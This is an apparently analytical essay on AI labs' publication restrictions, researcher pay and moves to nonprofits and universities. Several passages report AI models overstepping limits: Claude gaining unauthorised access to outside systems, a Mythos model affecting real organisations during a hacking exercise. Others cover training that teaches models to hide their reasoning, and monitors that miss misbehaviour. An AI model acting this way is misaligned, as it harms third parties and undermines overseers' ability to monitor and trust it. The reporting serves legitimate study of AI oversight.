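This explains why researchers stay, but not why the labs remain closed. If one leading lab reopened, it could pay this researcher $200,000 less than its rivals do, or pay the same and hire away their staff. With 100 such researchers it would save $20 million a year, the same as if all the other labs were open too. It stays closed because leaks would cost it more, $80 million in the earlier example. The calculation is different for a small lab with no product to protect. It can recruit from everyone who dislikes secrecy, and it may need only a few dozen of them. AMI seems to be in roughly this position.

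FAIR is the main difficulty for this explanation. From early 2023 until its extra review in 2025, it was an open lab inside a very rich company, and people frustrated by the rules at Google or OpenAI could have gone there. Yet SignalFire's figures for roughly those years show Meta keeping fewer of its recruits than the other three labs, and more than half of the original Llama paper's authors left within months of its publication. However, Meta was already favouring its commercial AI teams, and the SignalFire figures aren't specific to FAIR. Researchers there may have had the freedom to publish but not the computing power to do work worth publishing.

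DeepSeek is open too, but it probably isn't a realistic alternative for most researchers in London or California. The Hoover Institution found that over half of DeepSeek's researchers had never held a position outside China, so the company recruits largely from a different group of people.

Researchers might also stay because they don't much mind secrecy. Over a third of the industry-minded PhD candidates in Sauermann and Roach's survey would have given up publishing without extra pay. Under either explanation, few people would leave a closed lab for an open one, so counting departures can't show which is right. Knowing how much an open lab has to pay would help. If researchers want to publish but have nowhere comparable to go, AMI should be able to hire them for noticeably less than closed labs of similar size offer. If they don't care about publishing, AMI will have to pay the same. Stern's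 method would work if applied to researchers who hold offers from both kinds of lab at once.

A stronger test would be for a leading lab to start publishing its training methods again. If it then won more of the candidates who had offers from several labs, without raising pay, the explanation would look right. If its hiring didn't change, the other labs probably weren't losing many researchers because of secrecy. DeepMind's own records could show whether researchers whose papers it blocked were more likely to resign than colleagues in the same field with similar outside offers, and whether those who resigned took a pay cut to work somewhere more open.

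## Can alignment researchers still publish from inside closed labs?

A lab that hides how it trains its models can still let its safety staff publish. If it publishes a way to tell when a model is deceiving its users, a rival that copies the method gets a safer model but not necessarily a more capable one, so L, the cost of leakage, is small. The lab has more reason to withhold safety findings that expose its own failures or reveal how it trains its models. Alignment researchers who want to publish that kind of work therefore lose more by joining a closed lab.

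### Nicholas Carlini's move from DeepMind to Anthropic

Carlini works on adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can make models misbehave or leak data. He joined Google Brain after finishing his PhD in 2018 because he considered it by far the best place to do research in the open. Seven years later, he explained in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) why he was leaving. Brain had merged into DeepMind, and he no longer believed that DeepMind's leaders supported the security and privacy research he wanted to do. He had no complaint about his colleagues or immediate managers.

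He wrote that he had managed to publish only by forcing his papers through, "regardless of what the rules say". To outsiders, he seemed to be publishing without difficulty, and counting his papers would not have revealed the problem. A junior researcher facing the same reviewers might have given up.

Carlini believes that research on security and on the flaws of machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn and little time. He also thinks scientists should write papers for other scientists, without promotional enthusiasm or legal hedging. He wrote that DeepMind's leaders shared neither belief and that getting papers approved had become much harder over several years. He shared the details with colleagues but not in his public post, so it's unclear which papers the reviewers objected to. His second belief suggests that he was unhappy with their changes to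 the wording as well as with delays.

He spent several months choosing between joining Anthropic and starting a security nonprofit, for which he had potential funders. He also briefly considered a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of large models before their release. He also considered himself better at technical work than at advising others. And he could leave Anthropic after two months if it turned out badly, whereas a nonprofit or a university post would have required committing for two or three years.

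Anthropic withholds the methods behind its main models too, but Carlini thought its rule for his kind of work was right. As he understood it, Anthropic regards safety as research and publishes it because everyone needs to be safe and nobody yet knows how. It keeps its work on training the best models and designing products private, and doesn't regard that work as research. Some of its staff apply known safety techniques to products, and Carlini didn't expect them to publish.

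He based this on more than 20 hours of conversation with people at Anthropic, from co-founders to junior researchers. But he hadn't started work there, and people who are recruiting someone have an incentive to agree with him. He admitted he had received special treatment and didn't know whether anyone else could get the same assurances. He committed for only one year and advised never trusting a company completely. This caution is a sensible response to the problem Aghion and colleagues described, that a firm can withdraw a freedom once it has hired someone. It works best for a famous researcher with other offers.

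Carlini posted his account in March 2025, about a month before the Financial Times reported on DeepMind's embargo. Some of the newspaper's sources said the restrictions had directly caused them to leave, according to ITdaily, and one called being unable to publish "a career killer". The employees who spoke to Nolan in 2026 didn't mention publication, so it may have mattered more to the people who left early.

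### What the labs say and what they release

None of the three labs seems to have published detailed rules on which safety papers it will approve. OpenAI came closest in its 2018 charter, where it predicted that it would share more safety research while publishing less of everything else. Its 2026 principles don't repeat that prediction. The clearest description of Anthropic's position is Carlini's account, which comes from private conversations. The research the labs have released is a better guide to what they will approve than these statements are.

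Anthropic has released the most about its own failings. In October 2025 it published its first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own against people's wishes was very low but not fully negligible. They wrote the report as practice for ones that Anthropic's safety policy might later require. Two other employees reviewed it, as did METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic published both reviews. The employees' names are on the report and the internal review, so they got some public credit.

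Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is much longer. It covers some unreleased models, describes how the company monitors its use of AI, and includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, of the misalignment assessment. It also contains several embarrassing admissions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

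A month later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it noticed a set the search had missed and found the fourth case there. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

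Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had run a hacking exercise 43 times with Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. In nine runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The post is weaker evidence of openness, because the institute had already published its own report in August. Anthropic found the other four cases in its own records, but it had to notify the organisations affected, so it might not have been able to keep those cases secret for long.

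In April 2025, Google DeepMind published a long safety paper warning that human-level AI could arrive by 2030 and might "permanently destroy humanity" (Nolan, 2025, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*). That same week, Google had still not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already in use. A model card, or system card, describes a model's tests and known risks. On 2 April, Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that the card was coming, but a week later the card still hadn't appeared. Fortune called this an apparent breach of Google's promises to governments.

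A paper on the dangers of future AI does a company little harm, because it contains few trade secrets and doesn't reveal that a current product has failed a test. So researchers who work on general plans and methods can probably publish at DeepMind more easily than those who measure Gemini's flaws.

OpenAI also published a system card late, releasing its Deep Research tool in early 2025 and the card only weeks afterwards, according to Fortune. In February and March 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from gaps marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. So all four companies will sometimes let outsiders publish a serious assessment based on inside information.

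### Findings that the labs held back

The clearest reported examples of blocked findings are DeepMind's papers on Gemini's weaknesses and on flaws in other companies' models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the flaws were in OpenAI's models. DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with academics, according to ITdaily.

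The evidence is better for Anthropic because METR has compared the company's public documents with private ones. METR read drafts with and without the redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic also gave METR the full text for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6.

The most critical review came out on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling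 out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to wording and method after Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions. Letting such a harsh judgement through is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism. But readers of the public report still can't see the examples that made METR more worried.

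METR also found problems with the evidence in other sections. Reviewing the February 2026 report's argument that Anthropic's models couldn't automate research, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

| Section of Anthropic's reports | METR's view of the conclusion | METR's concern |
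|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February 2026 | Agreed that the risk was very low | The survey provided little evidence |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | Agreed that the risk was low | The methods might not detect a higher risk |
| Automated research, August 2026 | Agreed that the risk was low | The models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

The last row is from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that section on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said publicly that the speedup was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below 2. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated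 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the estimate but left out how close to 2 Anthropic thought the speedup was.

### How selective release biases the public record

A set of published findings can mislead even if each one is correct. Suppose a lab has a monitor, a system that watches its AI agents for misbehaviour. The lab tests it on 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it catches 12 and misses 8. The lab writes an accurate paper about each test, then publishes all 12 papers on the successes and blocks 6 of the 8 on the failures.

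| | Caught | Missed | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Published tests | 12 | 2 | 86% |

Outsiders who check the 14 published papers will find nothing wrong with them. More papers wouldn't help, because if the lab ran ten times as many tests and released them in the same way, the published success rate would still be 86% and readers would only be more confident in it.

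Readers could correct the figure if they knew how much the lab had blocked:

**true odds = published odds × (share of failures published ÷ share of successes published)**

Here the published odds of success are 12 to 2, or 6. The lab published all of its successes but only a quarter of its failures, so the true odds are 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, or 12 to 8. In practice, outsiders can't make this correction because they don't know what share of each the lab published. If the lab instead blocked half of its successes and half of its failures, it would publish only ten papers, but their success rate would be the correct 60%. A lab can therefore publish less without misleading people, because the bias comes from treating good and bad results differently.

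The reported blocks at DeepMind would make models look better than they are, whichever company makes them. A company that hides its own model's flaws normally risks a rival finding and publishing them. But if DeepMind also blocks papers about flaws in OpenAI's models, it removes one of the checks on OpenAI. University researchers can still publish only the flaws they can find without inside access.

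Some of the bias arises before anyone submits a paper for review. Researchers may choose a different project if they expect review to delay a comparison unfavourable to Gemini, and the study they didn't do would not appear on any list of blocked papers.

### Reasons to hold safety work back

Labs can have honest reasons for withholding some safety findings, such as the risk of speeding up other companies' capabilities research. METR encountered this problem when it studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

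Anthropic had shared training metrics, the computing power it used in each area of training, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. A competitor could use such figures to decide how to allocate its own computing power, so the concern about publishing them is reasonable. But the figures are also commercially valuable. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, gave both reasons for the redactions, according to Brinsa. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

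METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say which conclusions depended on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the study at all. He suggested that Congress should see the full version. Legislators don't train models, so showing it to them wouldn't help Anthropic's competitors unless it leaked.

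The other reason to withhold research is misuse, which OpenAI feared when it held back the full GPT-2. The same fear applies to some safety papers, such as those that explain precisely how to get round a model's safeguards or list what a monitor misses, because they are useful to criminals and others who want to evade these protections.

Carlini would reply that no single organisation can work out how to secure these systems, so researchers have to tell one another what they find. "Open by default" leaves room for exceptions, and it makes sense to delay publishing a flaw that a company can fix in a few months. Delay makes less sense when nobody knows how to fix the flaw, because there is no obvious date on which publishing becomes safe, and secrecy leaves fewer people looking for a solution.

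Both arguments for secrecy apply more strongly to details than to overall results. The lab in the example could announce that its monitor missed 8 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour without identifying the eight. An attacker would learn little from that, a competitor would learn nothing about training, and the public would know the correct success rate. A lab that withholds even the totals needs another justification, and an obvious possible motive is avoiding embarrassment.

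Publishing only totals helps the researchers who ran the tests much less, because other scientists can't build on a result without knowing how it was obtained. This affects some alignment researchers more than others. Those who study attacks that work on many companies' models can often demonstrate them on models available to the public, and so publish a full paper without using private information. A researcher testing Anthropic's internal monitoring has much better evidence and may do more to prevent an accident, but the most important results may reach only colleagues and a few evaluators at METR.

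## Does the change give universities and nonprofits an opening in alignment research?

Alignment researchers who want to decide for themselves what to publish can work at a university or a nonprofit. The argument that these employers now have an opening goes like this:

1. Leading AI companies have restricted what their researchers may publish.
2. Some researchers value publishing enough to give up a lot of pay for it.
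3. Universities and nonprofits can let them publish.
4. Universities and nonprofits can therefore hire people they would have lost to the companies before 2022.
5. Some of those people will work on alignment.

However, the companies have restricted alignment research less than most other work, so the researchers with the best reason to leave are mostly in other fields.

### Who would leave in order to publish

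Alignment researchers at the companies can still publish a good deal. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists contributing to papers, blog posts and talks among the typical projects. A researcher who takes this job loses control over which findings come out and in how much detail, but that is a smaller loss than giving up publishing altogether.

Capabilities researchers have lost more freedom to publish than alignment researchers have. But someone who has spent five years making language models cheaper to train will probably want to publish on that subject. A university that hires this person gains a good researcher but doesn't advance alignment research, and may set it back if the papers help companies build stronger models sooner.

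Some capabilities researchers would switch to alignment, since much of what they know about how models learn is useful there too. But they could work on many other subjects at a university. UC Irvine's *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML* (2026) invites applications from people working on new computing architectures, efficient training, the controllability of AI systems, safety, robotics and energy production, among other topics, so the department could fill the post without hiring anyone in alignment.

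A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how few researchers might move into alignment jobs at universities and nonprofits. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers choose jobs in a given year, and the best company offer would seriously restrict publication for 60% of them. If 10% of those care enough to take a university or nonprofit job instead, and 15% of that group choose alignment, the result is 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.15, or nine people. Nine good researchers a year would help a small field, but they would hardly change where most of the work happens, and universities and nonprofits could hire them only with funding for nine posts.

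### A lab, a nonprofit and a university

Current job advertisements allow an estimate of how much freedom to publish would have to be worth to a researcher near San Francisco who could join Anthropic's Alignment Science team, METR or the University of California, Berkeley.

As of 30 June 2026, Anthropic was advertising $350,000 to $500,000 plus equity in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment*. METR has two suitable posts. *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* involves running tests on models and writing up the results, while *Member of Technical Staff, Research* is closer to the Anthropic job. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) advertised a job leading research on AI safety at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. The university was also hiring professors in electrical engineering and computer science. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Professor*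 (2025) gives their pay for nine months, and the table includes the other three at the same rate, on the assumption that research grants cover them.

| Job | Advertised yearly salary | Midpoint | Gap below Anthropic | Gap as share of Anthropic's salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | $350,000–$500,000 | $425,000 | – | – |
| METR, evaluations | $286,000–$503,000 | $394,500 | $30,500 | 7% |
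| METR, research | $250,000–$450,000 | $350,000 | $75,000 | 18% |
| UC Berkeley, professor | $142,800–$210,400 | $176,600 | $248,400 | 58% |
| UC Berkeley, research scientist | $124,200–$156,000 | $140,100 | $284,900 | 67% |

If the jobs were otherwise the same, researchers would have to value freedom to publish at the amount in the fourth column every year to accept the lower salary. Stern's discount of about 20% comes to $85,000 on a salary of $425,000. That covers the gap for either METR job but only about a third of the gap for either Berkeley job. If researchers would instead give up a fixed $40,000, the inflation-adjusted amount the biologists gave up, that would cover the gap only for the METR evaluations job.

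METR is a nonprofit and has no shares to offer, so the value of Anthropic's equity adds to the pay gap. For a researcher willing to give up 20% of total pay, the METR research job loses its advantage once that equity is worth more than $12,500 a year, and the evaluations job does at about $68,000. Equity in a company of Anthropic's size is probably worth much more than either amount.

Anthropic already allows some publication, so moving would also give the researcher only part of the value of complete freedom to publish. Suppose the Anthropic job already provides three quarters of that value. Moving then adds only the remaining quarter, so complete freedom has to be worth four times the pay gap to make up for it. That is $122,000 a year for the METR evaluations job, $300,000 for the research job and $1.14 million for the Berkeley research post, the last of which is more than two and a half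 times the Anthropic salary.

Other differences favour Berkeley. University researchers usually have more say over their subject, and a tenure-track professor has the prospect of a permanent job. The more a researcher values these advantages, the less they need to value publishing to choose Berkeley. The advantages are smaller for the research scientist, whose one-year contract Berkeley will extend only if performance and funding allow. Professors can also earn money elsewhere. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of data from Akcigit and colleagues, second jobs began to provide a growing share of AI academics' income around 2017.

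An average discount is also a poor guide to whether Berkeley can fill a single post. For that, it needs only one alignment researcher who, like a few scientists in Sauermann and Roach's survey, would turn down almost any salary to keep publishing. Hiring twenty such researchers would be harder.

The nonprofit jobs look much more competitive, but largely because METR pays so well. It promises on its careers page base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs. In 2024, METR advertised $158,000 to $365,000 for a research scientist, so the midpoint for research jobs has since risen by about a third. Not every nonprofit can match this pay. A job site lists LawZero's *AI Safety Research Scientist (ML focus)* job in Montreal at C$80,000 to C$120,000, or very roughly US$60,000 to US$90,000, though the figure may be the site's own estimate.

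### Andy Konwinski's money for open research

Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, is trying to use the restrictions to keep researchers in universities. The Information reported in June 2026 that he was urging AI researchers not to work for big technology companies and wanted academics to publish more openly, in reaction to the companies publishing less. He is spending $100 million of his own money through the Laude Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) traces the problem to companies backing away from the deal that the labs of the 2010s offered academics.

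Konwinski's group, Laude, thinks companies are weakening academia through high pay as well as secrecy. It says companies paid two to three times as much as universities a decade ago and pay over ten times as much now (Heath, 2026, *The fight to keep AI research in the open*). Advertised salaries at Anthropic are three times those at Berkeley, so the larger figure probably reflects shares and the pay of the most sought-after people.

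By June 2026 Laude had made quick grants, called Slingshots, to 15 research teams. It was also backing longer projects, including ones under the economist Erik Brynjolfsson at Stanford and in the mathematician Terence Tao's group at UCLA. Its largest known commitment is $3 million a year for five years to a new AI Systems Lab at Berkeley under Ion Stoica, another Databricks co-founder. The lab is due to open in 2027, according to BusinessGhana's *Databricks, Perplexity co-founder pledges $100M on new fund for AI researchers*. Laude's board includes Jeff Dean, who in 2023 told Google's AI staff to hold back their papers.

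Grants of this size could close the pay gap for only a few people. Raising a Berkeley research scientist's salary to Anthropic's midpoint would cost $284,900, so Stoica's lab could do it for about ten people if it spent its whole $3 million that way. If each scientist would accept $85,000 less in exchange for freedom to publish, the lab would need to add only $199,900 per person and could hire 15. Freedom to publish therefore lets a lab hire more researchers with the same grant, even when they value it at far less than the pay gap.

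Little of this money seems meant for alignment. Konwinski told Heath that safety worries him less than who gets to define the future of AI, and that "there's a difference between safety and centralized control". The Laude Institute says Slingshots supports computer scientists who are turning research into startups or open-source infrastructure. Better open models and tools would help outside alignment researchers, who need models to experiment on, but they would also help everyone else.

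It is also hard to tell whom the money has kept in universities. Heath's podcast with Konwinski covers top researchers who turn down millions to stay in academia, but some of them might have stayed without him. By contrast, The Information reported a constant line of young AI PhDs waiting to talk to OpenAI at its booth at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, even though the conference is devoted to published papers and OpenAI withholds its main methods.

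### LawZero and Bengio's appeal

LawZero, which works on alignment, is the largest new nonprofit employer in the field. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, launched it in Montreal in June 2025. It is developing what it calls Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that could monitor AI agents and block dangerous actions.

LawZero's funding has grown very fast. It rose from US$30 million at launch to over US$35 million by August 2025, when the Gates Foundation added a grant, as Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million, which LawZero will use to enlarge its research team, open a Berlin office and set up its own computing facilities in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from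 Canada and Germany* (2026).

LawZero doesn't appear to have announced how many researchers it will hire. If it spent half of the new money on staff over five years, at an assumed full cost of C$250,000 per person per year, it could employ 120 people. That would be a big addition to alignment research outside companies. BetaKit reports that many on the research team have connections to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded and where LawZero began. This suggests LawZero has drawn heavily on an existing academic network, though some of those people may have worked at companies in between.

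On 8 October 2026 Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He argued that the companies' safety work wasn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. LawZero and similar organisations answered to no shareholders, but he wrote that they lacked "time, and people like you".

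The letter's main argument does not rely on the companies' publication rules. Bengio may have thought the subject would not be very persuasive to safety researchers who already publish. He conceded that there were real reasons to stay at the companies, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. A researcher who expects to prevent an accident from inside would have to be convinced that LawZero could do more to prevent one, and critics doubt that Scientist AI will be ready in time.

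Recent departures fit his emphasis on safety. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because of the risks AI companies were taking. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that important staff who remained there publicly endorsed the view that companies might be racing towards catastrophe, so sharing Coxon's fears evidently isn't enough to make people leave. Coxon said his colleagues had reluctantly accepted that the race was happening and were trying to make their own part of it as safe as they could.

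Joe Benton made the move that the argument predicts, but for a different reason. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* explains that he worried a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and that he wanted to show independent checks were possible. He didn't complain that Anthropic had blocked his papers. The openness he wanted concerns what companies must disclose, so he could have wanted to leave even with complete freedom to publish his own research.

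An employer that wants to recruit more people like Benton should probably advertise its independence from AI companies, and the influence that comes with it, ahead of its publication policy.

### Grants and posts elsewhere

Governments have started to pay for alignment research at other institutions too. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) joined a fund led by the United Kingdom that offers researchers grants of up to C$1.8 million, dedicated computing power and investment from private backers. The grants are open to several disciplines, including cognitive science, so a professor can take up alignment without leaving their university. Funding such work may be a cheaper way to expand the field than outbidding a lab for researchers.

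FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group with an office in Berkeley, offers some of what the labs offered academics in the 2010s. In its advertisement for a research scientist, it lists publishing among the duties and invites applicants with new ideas about alignment. It also lets people work remotely from most countries, so it can recruit researchers who don't want to move to California.

The number of university posts is a bigger limit. Berkeley's 2025 advertisement for professors covered up to seven positions across a large department, and it is unlikely that most of them went to alignment. The post at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence is for one person. None of these employers seems to publish figures on where its recruits worked before, so outsiders cannot tell how many would otherwise have joined a company.

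### Computing power, access and missing papers

Funding for salaries doesn't help much if researchers lack the resources to do the work. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, modern AI research requires data, specialised hardware and large-scale computing, with fixed costs that few universities can match.

A researcher who spent an entire C$1.8 million grant (about US$1.3 million) from the British-led fund on computing could run about 60 advanced AI chips for a year, assuming each rents for US$2.50 an hour. That would be ample for many experiments on existing models of moderate size, but far too little to train a model to compete with the leading ones. The fund's separate supply of computing power helps, as does the equipment Nvidia gave LawZero in July 2026, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and testing parts of Scientist AI at scale.

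Grants can't solve the separate problem of access to the models. Anyone with an account can ask a closed model questions and study its answers. But to find out whether the model is hiding something, a researcher may also need things only the company can provide: access to the model's internal calculations, versions from different stages of training to compare, or records of how the company's staff use it.

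Outside researchers also no longer get the labs' papers on training. A university group could read about the transformer in 2017 and build one, but a group studying today's leading models has to guess at much of the design. If it develops a way to catch deception by reading a model's written reasoning, the method may fail if the company graded that reasoning during training, as Anthropic has admitted doing. Without such disclosures, outsiders can't tell which models the method is reliable for.

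Secrecy therefore makes outside jobs more attractive but outside research harder. Suppose an alignment researcher could complete four good papers at a company, which would release three of them. At a university, with less computing power and no access to internal data, the same person might complete only two in the same time and publish both. Someone who cares about getting papers out would do better at the company. The university would be the better choice only if the researcher could be more than three quarters as productive there.

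The public might still prefer the university's two papers, because the company may have blocked the one with the bad news. The job that is better for a researcher's career can leave the public less informed, which is a good reason for governments and donors to fund research outside the companies that the job market wouldn't support.

Researchers have decent ways around these obstacles. They can download open-weight models, study their internals, retrain them and publish everything they find without a company's permission. DeepSeek also explains how it built its models, which replaces some of the papers that Google and OpenAI no longer write. Universities can build models themselves. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* recommends that they commit to this kind of public-interest work instead of competing on pay, and gives the example of Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities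 built with the national supercomputing centre. But the most capable models may behave in ways that smaller or older ones don't. For example, researchers can't learn much about a model that constantly suspects it is being tested by studying one that rarely does.

Access schemes deal with that weakness but reach few people. METR says it carried out the first independent evaluations to use internal information about training, and the first to test models that companies were using internally. It got this access by building relationships with the companies over several years, which a doctoral student with a good idea can't do. The companies can also change the terms of access.

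The most convincing reply is that some alignment work needs independence more than scale. METR, for example, is known both for a widely cited measure of how fast AI is improving and for a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. An AI company that published the first result would seem to be advertising, and it would have had little reason to publish the second. Reviewing a company's safety claims also requires independence, because the company's own employees can't do it credibly however good their access is.

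Theory needs even less. The Berkeley research scientist would develop formal frameworks for safe AI and decision-making methods with strong mathematical foundations, mostly using small experiments. A company has no great advantage in this work, and a professor can spend ten years on it. It is also the kind of work a company is most likely to neglect when under pressure to release its next model.

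### Nonprofits that keep secrets

Researchers who leave a company for a nonprofit may still not be free to publish. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit and one of the first organisations to work on alignment, decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private. In November, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them.

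MIRI, which had no product to protect, feared that insights into how to make AI safe could also help people build more powerful AI. It also wanted its researchers to pursue ideas without stopping to ask whether each step would be safe to share. It kept publishing some of its older theoretical work.

Researchers who joined MIRI to do the private work got neither a company's salary nor a public record of their work, so MIRI could recruit only people who cared a great deal about its mission or ideas. In December 2020 MIRI announced that this line of research had largely failed. Because MIRI had published so little of it, researchers elsewhere could learn little about what it had tried or why it hadn't worked, and might repeat the same mistakes.

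LawZero may face a similar choice. It plans to publish the results of its tests, and its advertisement for a director of evaluations mentions peer-reviewed papers, technical reports and model cards. But it also wants Scientist AI to be highly capable. If the design works, a paper explaining how to train it might help someone build the kind of autonomous agent Bengio is trying to prevent.

METR holds things back for a more ordinary reason, which is that it has to protect the confidential information companies show it. Benton will probably face this restriction. The Berkeley research scientist will see much less confidential information, but the job includes writing peer-reviewed articles, which no AI company has to approve.
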